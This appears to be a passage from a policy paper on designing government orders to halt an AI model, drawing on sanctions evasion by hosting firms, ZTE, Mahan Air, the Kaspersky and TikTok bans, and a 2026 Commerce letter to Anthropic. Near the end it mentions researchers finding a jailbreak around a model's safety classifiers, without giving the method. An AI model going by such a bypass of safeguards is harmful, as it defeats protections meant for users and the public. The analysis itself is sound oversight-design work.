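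The leak probably hastened Stark's restructuring, since PQ Hosting Plus appeared five days later. But it can't explain the transfers to UFO Hosting, which had started four weeks before the leak. Recorded Future thinks Stark had probably anticipated sanctions by April. Journalists had already written about Stark's links to cyberattacks, so the owners could have seen the risk without the leak.

Aeza's infrastructure moved after its listing, so keeping a listing secret until publication does not prevent a transfer, but it may deny the target a few weeks to prepare. Secrecy is easier for a single agency than for the EU, where every member government sees the draft because all of them must agree to the listing.

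An AI developer would often see a halt order coming too, because it would know about the incident or dispute behind it. To make evasion harder, the government could serve the order on the developer and its known hosts at the same time. The order could also cover anyone who received the model or its computing contracts during a set period beforehand. Stark's first transfers would have fallen outside a 30-day period but within a 60-day one. American bankruptcy law similarly lets courts undo some payments made in the 90 days before a filing.

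Dutch investigators described WorkTitans, the company that took over Stark's infrastructure, as newly established, but the incorporation document that KrebsOnSecurity obtained dates it to 2019. Looking only for newly formed companies would therefore have been less useful than noticing that a recruitment firm had suddenly acquired a hosting business, a mismatch of the kind OFAC's 2026 advisory warns about.

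These transfers were fast partly because they needed little physical work. A registry can record a new holder for a block of IP addresses while the servers stay where they are. An AI developer could similarly transfer its contract for chips without moving the chips.

### What gave Stark away

The EU's decision, published in its legal database EUR-Lex, gave Stark's registration number, its London address and two websites. The EU described the address as a maildrop, so it was unlikely to lead anyone to the servers. The decision also mentioned PQ Hosting several times without listing it. EU guidance on ownership and control may well have extended the freeze to PQ Hosting, because one of the listed brothers owned it, but a supplier that only searched the list for company names would not have found it.

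| Clue | What connected the companies | Did the EU name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | The Neculiti brothers ran both Stark and PQ Hosting | Yes |
| Website | PQ Hosting Plus used email addresses at pq.hosting | Yes |
| Telephone number | PQ Hosting Plus reused one from PQ Hosting | No |
| Network number | PQ Hosting Plus took over Stark's | No |
| Address blocks | Some passed from Stark to PQ Hosting Plus and then to WorkTitans | No |
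| Technical contact | One email address lay behind the registry records of all three successors | No |
| Traffic | The same patterns of malicious activity moved to WorkTitans' network | No |

The website was the most useful detail the EU published. Anyone who compared it with the registry record for PQ Hosting Plus could have linked that company to the sanctioned one on the day of the listing. The same comparison didn't work for WorkTitans, whose records used the new brand's website.

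The technical contact's email address stayed in use longer. Recorded Future attributed it to a Russian network operator and linked it to the records of PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans. An AI developer that moved its work to a new company might keep the same engineers as administrators of its cloud accounts. A host could check for this if the government gave it the engineers' names, though an engineer may also have taken a job with an unrelated employer.

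### Naming the managers

OFAC named Aeza's owners, which made it harder for them to own a successor openly, but this did not cover people who had no earlier role in the company. Cyberwarzone's *Sanctions Hit Russia’s Bulletproof Hosting Provider* reports that the November listings included new directors.

Removing managers may not stop a company. Russian police arrested two of Aeza's three owners over a drug marketplace on its servers, and the Treasury said the third was running the company in their absence. An AI model could also keep running after its developer's executives left, as long as someone still had the passwords and paid for the servers.

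A person's name can stay useful for much longer than a company's. Intel 471 had known since 2017 that Alexander Volosovik, a Russian, was behind one long-standing bulletproof hosting service. Britain sanctioned him and the hosting company Media Land in November 2025. Prosecutors can also charge people and companies together. A federal grand jury in Ohio indicted three Russians and the hosting services they ran, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*.

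This approach would probably work better against a lawful AI developer like Alder AI than against Aeza. Alder AI's managers and engineers would mostly live within reach of American courts and want to keep working in the industry, so an order that bound them personally, whichever company employed them, would make a quick move to a new company much less attractive.

### Naming network resources

Stark's old network number would have remained a good identifier for months after the EU listing. GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* reports that malicious traffic from it peaked between mid-August and mid-September 2025 and had almost stopped by November 10, 174 days after the listing. The number's registered holder had changed before the listing, but if the EU had named the number, other networks could have recognised it whichever company held it.

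They would then have needed to recognise its replacement. WorkTitans had its own network number 35 days after the listing, so officials would have had to update the order. Naming the address blocks as well would have linked the two networks, because some of the blocks moved with the business. Recorded Future argues that sanctions will remain ineffective against hosts with this much control over network resources unless the RIPE NCC intervenes. A registry could make such a move harder by refusing to record the transfer, while a bank freezing an account might not notice the move.

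Network addresses, like the street addresses on the Entity List, can later pass to someone innocent. A host may also have lawful customers in the same block of addresses. An order that named blocks should therefore expire unless officials confirmed that the target was still using them.

In October 2026, American authorities used an order against a thing, the domain virtualine.net. The US Department of Justice announced the seizure in *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, listed five other names that the hosting service used, including Secury and Omegatech. The government could take the domain without first working out which legal person stood behind each name, though seizing a domain does not switch off the servers.

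The Dutch seizure took servers offline, and KrebsOnSecurity published a message telling THE.Hosting customers that the data on their servers was lost. If officials seized the machines running the model Finch, they might destroy evidence of what it had done, as well as the work of unrelated businesses on the same hardware.

Network identifiers would be most useful in an order to stop offering a model to the public, because customers have to reach the model at some address. They would help little against a developer that kept running the model inside its own network.

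## Denial orders and the people around the named company

The Dutch case against MIRhosting's operator depends on showing that an outsider supplied a company under sanctions. A BIS denial order bars a named party from taking part in American exports, and the order itself also bars everyone else from supplying that party. BIS uses denial orders to punish breaches of the export rules and issues temporary ones to prevent imminent breaches.

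### The standard text

BIS's *Standard Terms of Orders Denying Export Privileges* has three main clauses.

| Clause | Whom it addresses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the named party | The denied person | Forbids it to take part in any transaction involving exported items under American control, or to benefit from one |
| Ban on suppliers | Everyone | Forbids exporting such items to the denied person, financing its purchases, buying exported items from it or servicing those it has |
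| Related persons | People and companies connected with the denied person | Lets BIS extend the order to them after giving notice |

The ban on the named party covers negotiating, storing and financing as well as buying. It also covers benefiting from a transaction, which is useful against front companies. If a subsidiary bought American chips abroad and let Alder AI train on them, Alder AI would benefit even though it had signed nothing.

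The standard text does not mention successors or employees, so BIS adds them in individual orders. Its order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, appeared in the Federal Register (2018). It covered the company's "successors, assigns, directors, officers, employees, representatives, or agents", but only "when acting for or on their behalf". (Assigns are people to whom a company transfers its rights.)

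That limit makes sense for employees, who may later buy American goods in another job. It makes less sense for successors, because a company that buys a business normally runs it for its own benefit, and the seller may no longer exist. On a strict reading, the wording would not cover a buyer that ran Finch for its own profit. A halt order should put successors in a separate phrase without the limit.

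The ban on suppliers applies to any person, and most of it does not depend on what the supplier knew. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* prohibits anyone from violating a denial order, and separately forbids aiding a violation or trying to evade the rules. Wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The named party, or anyone who wants to deal with it, can ask BIS for permission. A halt order could include a similar procedure for a host that needs a few days to protect other customers' data.

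"Servicing" means installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing. It does not clearly include renting out computing power on the host's own chips, and BIS has long treated such rentals as outside its export rules. A halt order would need to add hosting, electricity and network connections to that definition.

The standard text also refers to goods that someone obtains from a denied person "in the United States", so BIS can name a party located there, whereas the Entity List includes no US persons. But a denial order governs exports, so Alder AI could probably keep selling Finch to American customers from American data centres.

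### Adding related persons

Section 766.23 of the export regulations (eCFR, *Related persons*) lets BIS extend a denial order to people connected with the target by "ownership, control, position of responsibility, affiliation, or other connection" in business. BIS must have reason to believe that the person is related and that the order should apply to them to prevent evasion. It must normally give them notice and a chance to object. The connection can arise after the original order, so BIS can add a company that did not exist at the time.

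These grounds are much wider than the 50 Percent Rule. Alder Compute would qualify through its affiliation with Alder AI, and a chief engineer might qualify through a position of responsibility. "Other connection" could describe almost any regular customer, so the requirement to show a risk of evasion is an important limit. But BIS has to find and name each related person, while OFAC's rule applies automatically.

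A related person can appeal only on whether it is related to the target and whether the order is justified to prevent evasion. It can't reopen the case against the target. That is still more of a right to appeal than Kuncha Kerimova says OFAC gave her when it froze Heritage Trust.

BIS can act faster with a temporary denial order, which lasts up to 180 days according to the eCFR. BIS can issue one without warning the target or the related persons named in it. A halt order issued this way would give a developer less time to move its contracts than Stark had after the EU's draft list leaked. The drawback is that related persons may not oppose a temporary order or its renewal, according to a 2023 Commerce Department decision in the Federal Register. They can appeal to an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to an Under Secretary of Commerce.

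### How suppliers stopped ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE settled charges that it had supplied American equipment to Iran and North Korea and hidden the evidence. It admitted 380 violations and agreed to pay combined penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on the condition that ZTE break no more rules and give truthful information.

ZTE told the government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that this was false. It had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses. On April 15 BIS activated the denial order, which was to run until March 13, 2025.

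The order named two companies, ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun. American suppliers had to stop selling to them at once, but the order did not require either company to close a factory. An estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products were American, including Qualcomm chips and Corning glass for its phones, according to an article on JD Supra. The law firm Wiley, in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), noted that the ban covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software.

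On May 9, 24 days after the order, ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its major operating activities had ceased. When it asked BIS for leniency in March, ZTE had argued that it would have been irrational to risk a denial order, "which would effectively destroy the Company", just to avoid disciplining some employees. BIS replied that much of ZTE's earlier conduct had also been irrational.

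Most of ZTE's components came from outside the United States, so the share of American parts matters less than how hard they were to replace. ZTE could not sell a phone without its main chip. The company also wanted to keep doing business with American companies, which gave it a reason to obey the order and negotiate instead of looking for smugglers.

It did not have to negotiate for long. On May 13 President Trump said he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business. BIS approved a new settlement on June 8, on these terms:

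- ZTE would pay $1 billion within 60 days.
- It would put another $400 million into an escrow account at an American bank within 90 days. BIS could claim the money if ZTE broke the agreement.
- It would replace its board and senior management within 30 days.
- For ten years, it would pay for a compliance team that BIS chose and that reported to BIS.
- BIS could impose a new ten-year denial order if ZTE broke the terms during those ten years.

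The payment, the escrow and the $361 million ZTE had paid in 2017 made up a civil penalty of $1.761 billion. BIS ended the denial on July 13, after 89 days (*Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018, Against Zhongxing Telecommunications*, Federal Register, 2018). The escrow and the monitors gave BIS some leverage over ZTE after the company regained its suppliers. A government that lifted a halt order in return for safety improvements would need similar leverage.

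An AI developer that rents its chips depends on its host at least as heavily as ZTE depended on Qualcomm. A ban on new supplies would work more slowly against a developer that owns its chips, because a model can run for years on the same machines, whereas ZTE needed new parts for every phone. To stop the model quickly, the ban would have to cut off what those machines use every day, such as electricity and network connections.

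### Eighteen years of orders against Mahan Air

Mahan Air is an Iranian airline that obtained three Boeing 747s through the British group Balli and an Armenian airline. In March 2008 BIS issued a 180-day temporary denial order against all of them. It dropped the British and Armenian parties in 2009 but has renewed the order against Mahan more than thirty times. ПРАЙМ's *Минторг США продлил экспортные ограничения в отношении Mahan Airway* (2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department had extended the order for another year.

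The renewal in the Federal Register (2025) gives the order's history. The table shows the main additions.

| Date | Party added | Connection with Mahan |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Gatewick and two individuals | Gatewick booked Mahan's cargo in the United Arab Emirates |
| August 2011 | Kerman Aviation and two others | Kerman later helped Mahan try to move two Airbus jets from the French register to the Iranian one |
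| April 2012 | Mahan Air General Trading and two British companies | Ali Eslamian, whom BIS had added in 2011, owned and ran the British companies |
| February 2013 | Mehdi Bahrami | He ran Mahan's Istanbul office |
| May 2015 | Al Naser Airlines of Iraq and two others | They worked together to buy aircraft for Mahan |
| July 2015 | Sky Blue Bird Group and its chief executive | They helped Al Naser obtain the aircraft |

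The additions often came too late. On May 9, 2015, Mahan announced that it had acquired nine aircraft. BIS added Al Naser, which had supplied them, to the order 12 days later. None of the eight related persons still on the order in 2025 had appealed, which suggests they had little need to buy American goods in their own names.

The October 2025 order named the same twelve parties as the December 2018 order, although Mahan had used many other intermediaries. The government dealt with several of those through separate denial orders, the Entity List or OFAC designations. A share register would not have shown Mahan's interest in one of them, the Turkish parts supplier Pioneer Logistics. The head of Mahan's sales agent in Thailand held shares in the company, but swore in an affidavit that they were "actually the property of and owned by Mahan" and that he voted as Mahan instructed.

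Mahan also found new routes for acquiring aircraft. According to BIS, five Boeing 777s once registered in the United States left storage in China in July 2025 and flew through Indonesia to Cambodia under temporary Madagascan registrations. They then left for Iran and reportedly switched off their transponders over Afghanistan. The Treasury said Mahan received at least three more 777s through the United Arab Emirates and Oman in summer 2026 (Xinhua, *U.S. sanctions 27 Iranian airlines with third country firms targeted*, 2026).

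The order did stop some deals. In 2012 BIS made a freight forwarder return an aircraft engine that a Turkish company had bought for Mahan, and in 2015 its agents detained two Airbus jets before they could leave the United States. After BIS disclosed in the December 2017 renewal that Al Naser had leased two aircraft from a Romanian company, the leases ended and the aircraft went back to their owner. In each case American authorities could reach the goods or put pressure on a supplier.

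Mahan could survive on used aircraft and occasional shipments of parts, and it had little lawful American business to lose. The American government has increasingly targeted the companies that work with it. After sanctions in April and July on businesses that serviced Mahan's flights, the U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) listed four more cargo and sales agents in September 2026.

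A foreign developer with its own chips and a copy of its model's weights would be closer to Mahan than to ZTE. It might be even harder to stop, because weights, unlike aircraft, don't need spare parts and can be sent across a border electronically.

### Who must obey a court

BIS can fine someone for breaching a denial order without first going to court. Congress made it unlawful for anyone to violate the export rules, so the order's ban on supplying the named company can apply to everyone. An injunction binds fewer people, but a judge can punish disobedience as contempt, with daily fines or jail until the person complies.

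Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. Each must have "actual notice" of the injunction to be bound.

An agency cannot enlarge this group by adding words to its order. The National Labor Relations Board, for example, must ask a federal appeals court to enforce its orders before anyone can be held in contempt for disobeying them. This is why the Supreme Court read "successors and assigns" narrowly in *Regal Knitwear*.

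The Court went further in *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973). The board had ordered a bottling company to give a sacked driver his job back, with back pay. The company then sold its business to All American Beverages, which knew of the order and carried on the business without substantial change. All American was a genuine buyer and had not sacked the driver, but the Court held that it had to reinstate him and share liability for his back pay. A buyer who knows of such a liability can ask for a lower price or an indemnity, and All American had also been given a hearing before the board.

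This decision may help the halt order reach the competitor that buys Finch at a fair price. If the competitor knew of the order and took over Alder AI's staff, customers and model, its position would be much like All American's. If it bought only a copy of the weights, the comparison would be weaker. The case also concerned one worker's rights under labour law, and a court might not extend it to an AI system. Congress can avoid some of this doubt by covering successors in a statute, as it did for TikTok.

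The table compares a denial order worded like ZTE's with an injunction against the same company.

| Person | Denial order | Injunction |
|---|---|---|
| An officer acting for the company, who knows of the order | Applies | Applies |
| A shell company run by the old managers, who know of the order | Applies when the shell acts for the old company, and BIS can add it as a related person | Applies if the shell is a disguised continuance |
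| A supplier that knows of the order and keeps helping the company break it | Applies to the supplies it covers | Applies if the supplier acts in concert with the company |
| A supplier that has not heard of the order | Usually applies, though ignorance may reduce the penalty | No contempt |
| A genuine buyer of the business that knows of the order | Doubtful if the buyer acts only for itself | May apply under *Golden State* |

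Publication in the Federal Register legally counts as notice of a denial order to everyone it affects. In a contempt case, however, the government has to show that the person actually knew of the order, although an email to a host's lawyer could be enough. So officials who might need a court's help should send a halt order directly to every known host and reseller, and keep proof that it arrived.

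A contempt finding has less force against someone willing to pay for disobeying. While Mahan and Balli were fighting over the three 747s, a British court ordered Mahan to take them out of Iran and ground them in the Netherlands. Mahan's chairman replied in January 2010 that the airline had 158,000 advance bookings for the aircraft and would rather pay damages. The court found Mahan in contempt that February. Almost a year later, Mahan told the court it was keeping the aircraft in Iran, ready to return to service.

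## The Kaspersky and TikTok bans and their reach to resellers and hosts

In 2024 the US government adopted two measures that, unlike denial orders, restricted software services used inside the country. In April Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. In June the Commerce Department banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company.

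### How the Kaspersky ban defined the company

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) defines "Kaspersky" as Kaspersky Lab, Inc. of Massachusetts "together with all affiliates, subsidiaries, and parent companies". The published text sets no ownership threshold and does not explain what makes a company an affiliate.

Several companies shared the American business, so a narrower definition would have left gaps:

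- Kaspersky Lab, Inc. offered the products in the United States.
- AO Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company, held the rights to the software.
- Kaspersky Labs Limited, a British company with its headquarters in Moscow, owned the Massachusetts company.
- Kaspersky Lab Switzerland GmbH sold licences to American users through the Kaspersky website.

If BIS had named only the Massachusetts company, the Swiss one could have kept selling. The same definition in a halt order would cover Alder Compute, because a sister company is an affiliate in any ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the definition would cover a company in which Alder AI owns a fifth of the shares.

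BIS also put the British parent and two Russian companies on the Entity List that day (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*, 2024). It did not list the Massachusetts company, a US person, but the ban still covered that company because BIS issued the ban under separate powers over information technology from foreign adversaries.

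The Justice Department referred the Kaspersky case in August 2021, but BIS did not serve the company with a proposed ban until October 2023. Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing. BIS refused because employees in Russia would still have had access to customers' systems. A developer facing a halt order might make a similar offer, and officials could judge it by who would still have technical access afterwards.

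### Resold, embedded and rebranded products

The ban covers cybersecurity products and antivirus software that Kaspersky "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied, in whole or in part". It also covers other companies' products that contain Kaspersky software, including "white-labeled" ones, which another business sells under its own brand. BIS thought these were especially risky because users were less likely to know where the code came from. Campus Technology's *Federal Ban of Kaspersky Sales Cites 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024) points out that a 2017 directive to federal agencies had excluded such products.

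The Kaspersky ban also covers intermediaries. Nobody in the United States, and no US person elsewhere, may resell the software, build it into another product or license it for either purpose.

This wording would work well against a reseller that offered Finch under its own brand. It would also cover Wren, the retrained version of Finch, even if a competitor had bought the weights and done the retraining, because Alder AI developed part of the result. But "in part" could also cover hundreds of unrelated programs to which Alder AI's engineers may have contributed code. BIS limited this problem by confining the ban to security software and exempting purely informational services, such as training and consulting. A halt order could limit it by referring only to models derived from Finch's weights.

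The ban took effect in two stages:

| Date | What had to stop |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2024 | New agreements between Kaspersky, or its successors and assignees, and US persons |
| September 29, 2024 | Kaspersky's updates and its cloud-based threat detection for American users, and resale, integration and licensing by anyone else |

Read literally, this gave resellers 71 days longer than Kaspersky to make new sales. The extra time may have been of little use, because buyers often have to accept a licence agreement with Kaspersky, which could count as a new agreement. In a halt order, the same gap would let resellers sign up customers after the developer had stopped, so both should have the same deadline for ending new sales.

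Users face no penalty for keeping Kaspersky's software. This exemption makes sense for antivirus programs, which quickly lose their value without updates. A downloaded AI model doesn't depend on updates in the same way, so a customer with a copy of Finch's weights could use it for years.

### The transfer to UltraAV

Kaspersky had promised to fight the ban, but on July 15, five days before the first deadline, it said it would start winding down its American operations (Axios, *Kaspersky Lab shutting down U.S. operations*, 2024). It then handed about a million customers to Pango, an American company that would move them to its own antivirus program, UltraAV (Axios, *Kaspersky offloads U.S. antivirus customers to Pango Group*, 2024).

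The switch to UltraAV was automatic. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete* describes customers who woke up to find Kaspersky's program gone and UltraAV running in its place. Many said they had not agreed to this. The companies replied that they had emailed customers from September 5, about two weeks before the first transfers, and that they could have cancelled. Pango Group's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* says the aim was to avoid leaving anyone unprotected.

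BIS urged Kaspersky's customers to find new vendors and allowed updates until September 29 to give them time. But neither its announcement nor the published determination mentions a bulk transfer, or the possibility that Kaspersky would use its last weeks of updates to install another company's software.

The ban's wording still seems to allow the transfer. Pango may have been an assignee of the customer contracts, but the ban restricts assignees only in relation to Kaspersky's products. Axios reported that the customers would stop using Kaspersky's technology entirely, and SecurityWeek traced UltraAV's engine to an Indian company, Max Secure Software. BIS does not appear to have adopted the arguable reading that Kaspersky "supplied" UltraAV by delivering it in an update. That reading would have punished Kaspersky for removing its own software. Pango Group said the agreement complied with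 the law.

Some features of the deal might worry an investigator. The two companies were already business partners, and Pango had separated from its parent company only two days before customers heard about the transfer. The deal was acceptable because different code was running afterwards. A halt order should likewise let Alder AI move its customers to another developer's model, provided officials could check that the new model was not Finch under another name.

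### How the TikTok law names its target

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which GovInfo publishes, became law on April 24, 2024. It applies to apps and websites operated, directly or through affiliates, by any of the following:

- ByteDance, Ltd.
- TikTok
- a subsidiary of or successor to either one, if a foreign adversary controls it
- a company that any of these owns or controls, directly or indirectly

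The President can add other companies' apps after giving public notice and reporting to Congress. To be added, an app must let users share content and have more than a million monthly users.

"ByteDance, Ltd." is a particular legal person, while "TikTok", with no "Inc." or "LLC", is better known as a brand. Using the brand spares the drafter working out which TikTok company operates what, but leaves some doubt about who is on the list.

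Under the Act, a foreign adversary controls a company if the company is a foreign person based or organised in an adversary country, such as China; if such persons together own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly; or if it is subject to their direction or control, regardless of how much they own.

The threshold is far below the 50 percent in OFAC's rule, so it would cover a company in which Alder AI kept 49 percent. The direction-or-control test could still apply if Alder AI kept only 10 percent but its managers directed the company.

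The Act's limit on successors fits its purpose, because Congress objected to Chinese control and a sale to an independent American buyer would end that control. The Kaspersky ban, by contrast, covers any successor. A halt order should normally do the same, because a dangerous model may be just as dangerous after Alder AI sells it.

### The duty on app stores and hosts

The Act prohibits app stores and internet hosting services from enabling TikTok's distribution, maintenance or updating (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Hosting includes cloud computing, virtual servers and domain name servers. The Act does not directly order ByteDance to switch TikTok off, but ByteDance must give American users their account data if they ask for it before the ban starts.

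A store or host that violates the Act can face a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. The law firm Pillsbury calculated that the maximum penalty for an app with 150 million users could be $750 billion. The Attorney General can't use the Act against individual users.

A penalty per user suits a social network, but it would be weak against a developer that ran a model privately. If 300 employees used Finch inside Alder AI, the maximum under the same formula would be $1.5 million. The penalty of up to $20 million a day in Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* would be a better deterrent.

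The hosting duty is also limited to hosting in the United States for users in the United States. An American data centre could therefore run the app for customers in Europe, and a Canadian one could run it for Americans. The first gap would be serious in a halt order, since a dangerous model running on American chips may be no safer when its customers are abroad.

A company that runs its own servers might escape too. The Act defines hosting as providing resources "to an individual or organization", and lawyers could argue that a company does not provide a service to itself. Heim and colleagues' proposal would close this gap.

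### The deadline and the delays

The ban was due to start on January 19, 2025, 270 days after the Act became law. On January 17, the Supreme Court upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), rejecting a free-speech challenge by two TikTok companies and a group of users. President Biden, who was about to leave office, had said he would not enforce the deadline, according to Fitzhenry's *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (2025).

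TikTok switched off its American service anyway, late on January 18. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) notes that it was back before many users noticed it was gone. After taking office on January 20, President Trump told the Attorney General to delay enforcement for 75 days (The Race to the Bottom, *TikTok's Journey to the West*). More delays followed.

The Act allowed the President to delay the ban once, for up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was a path to a sale, that the parties had made significant progress and that binding agreements were in place. Trump's order relied instead on his constitutional responsibility for national security.

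The Justice Department sent letters to reassure the companies that bore the legal duty. The reporter Charlie Savage listed recipients including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Akamai, Fastly, Digital Realty Trust, LG Electronics and T-Mobile. Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, also received letters. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argued that the department was advancing a radical theory that let the President nullify Congress's powers over foreign affairs.

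His objection is strong, since Congress had set narrow conditions for a delay and the Supreme Court had just upheld the Act. The episode also shows a weakness in relying on intermediaries. Only the Attorney General could seek penalties under the Act, so one department's promise not to seek them was enough for stores and hosts to keep serving TikTok. A halt order would be harder to suspend informally if the law also let someone else, such as an independent agency, ask a court to enforce it.

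The list of recipients includes cloud hosts, content delivery networks, a data centre landlord, a television maker and a phone company. A popular AI model could depend on just as many companies, so the list is a useful guide to whom officials might have to notify.

### Did the joint venture meet the test for a sale?

The Act lifts the ban after a "qualified divestiture". For a deal to qualify, the President must determine that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app. He must also determine that the deal rules out "any operational relationship" between the app's American operations and former affiliates under foreign adversary control. Such relationships include cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

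Trump made that determination in an executive order on September 25, 2025. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee gives the grounds: the apps would be under American control; the joint venture would control the algorithm, code and content moderation; Oracle would store sensitive user data; and software and data flows would be closely monitored.

The deal to form TikTok's U.S. joint venture closed in January 2026. iClarified's *TikTok Finalizes U.S. Joint Venture to Secure App's Operations* (2026) reports that ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the new company. Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX took 15 percent each, and other investors took the rest. ByteDance's stake was just below the statutory threshold of 20 percent, which shows how precisely a company can design a deal around a published number.

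The government has a reasonable case on the first requirement. The Justice Department (2026) concluded that the joint venture works independently of ByteDance, has majority American ownership and has revised the algorithm and security programme. Its opinion concerned a separate ban on TikTok on government devices, but the same facts are relevant to control under the 2024 Act. A stake below 20 percent would not meet the requirement if ByteDance still directed the company.

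The second requirement is harder to satisfy. Reuters reported in September 2025 that ByteDance would keep TikTok's American business operations while giving up control of data, content and the algorithm, according to a later Reuters story carried by Hiru News. If ByteDance runs the business side of an app whose data and algorithm belong to the joint venture, the two companies presumably have to work together every day, which looks like an operational relationship. Supporters of the deal can answer that Congress left the determination to the President and was mainly worried about data and the algorithm, but the Act rules out "any" operational relationship.

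Critics also point out how little changed for users. In July 2026, Masnick noted in *tiktok ban* (Masnick, Bode and colleagues) that users kept the same app and that ByteDance still owned part of the company. He argued that the device ban plainly still applied, because it covers successor apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance. The Justice Department read those words as requiring a controlling stake. The White House budget office accepted that reading, and that August *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) allowed TikTok back on government devices.

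Challenging the deal in court would have been difficult. The Act requires anyone challenging a determination to sue within 90 days. If that period began with the September order, it ended on December 24, 2025, about a month before the deal closed. If a halt order ends after a sale, the period for challenges should start when the sale is complete and its terms are public.

### Who had the duty and who acted first

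| Question | Kaspersky | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ban bind the named company? | Yes | Mainly a duty to hand over user data |
| Does it bind intermediaries? | Yes, resellers and companies that build in the software | Yes, app stores and hosts |
| Does it cover successors? | All of them | Only those under foreign adversary control |
| Who acted first? | Kaspersky, five days before the first deadline | TikTok, hours before the deadline |
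| What happened next? | Its American customers moved to another product | The service returned within a day |

Both companies acted before their deadlines, although the main duty in TikTok's case fell on its suppliers. TikTok could not run for long without them, so threatening them also put pressure on TikTok. That pressure eased once the government promised not to penalise the suppliers. Kaspersky had no similar promise and had to stop even if every reseller was willing to continue.

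A halt order should therefore bind both the developer and its intermediaries. The developer can shut a model down with the least damage to customers' data, and a host can disconnect the model if the developer refuses.

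## Orders that name software or data centres instead of companies

The Commerce Department's June 12, 2026, letter to Anthropic had a much narrower target than the Kaspersky and TikTok bans. It restricted two AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for every user that evening, even though the letter only required a licence before foreigners could get access to them.

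### The letter of June 12

The order was an is-informed letter, a kind of private notice BIS had used earlier in the SMIC case. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China.

In the June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or foreign person, according to a copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick singled out no customers, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience.

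A foreign person is an individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or a company incorporated elsewhere. The export rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The letter therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in the United States.

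According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic did not do so. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off access because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

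The worldwide shutdown was therefore a side effect of what Anthropic didn't know about its customers. If Alder AI had already collected its users' passports, the same letter would have let it keep selling Finch to Americans at home and let its American engineers keep running and training the model. A government that wants a model shut down has to order that directly, because the next developer may be better prepared.

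### Whether the letter bound the cloud marketplaces

Customers could also get Fable 5 from other companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it through its own service, Bedrock, and through a platform on AWS that Anthropic operated (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud, Microsoft and the coding service GitHub Copilot offered it too.

The letter seems to have bound only Anthropic directly, and Anthropic passed the restriction on to resellers. The letter's published wording addresses Anthropic as "you" and does not mention resellers, and the resellers' notices don't refer to any order addressed to them. About four hours after the letter arrived, AWS announced that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to a copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). GitHub (2026) said it had suspended Fable 5 "following Anthropic's announcement".

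Amazon might still have broken the law by refusing, since the export rules forbid helping someone else violate them. But if a reseller kept running its own copy against the developer's wishes, its lawyers could argue that the developer was no longer exporting anything, so there was no violation to help with. Nobody had to settle this question, because every reseller cooperated.

Amazon was also an unusually easy case because its own researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") had prompted the letter. A small company that only resold Finch would have more reason to take the word "you" literally. This matters most for resellers that control access themselves, as AWS did through Bedrock. A business that only forwards its customers' questions to the developer's servers loses the model when the developer switches it off.

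### Renamed and modified versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. It released Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations. If Commerce had restricted only Fable 5, the version named in the jailbreak report, Mythos 5 would have stayed available.

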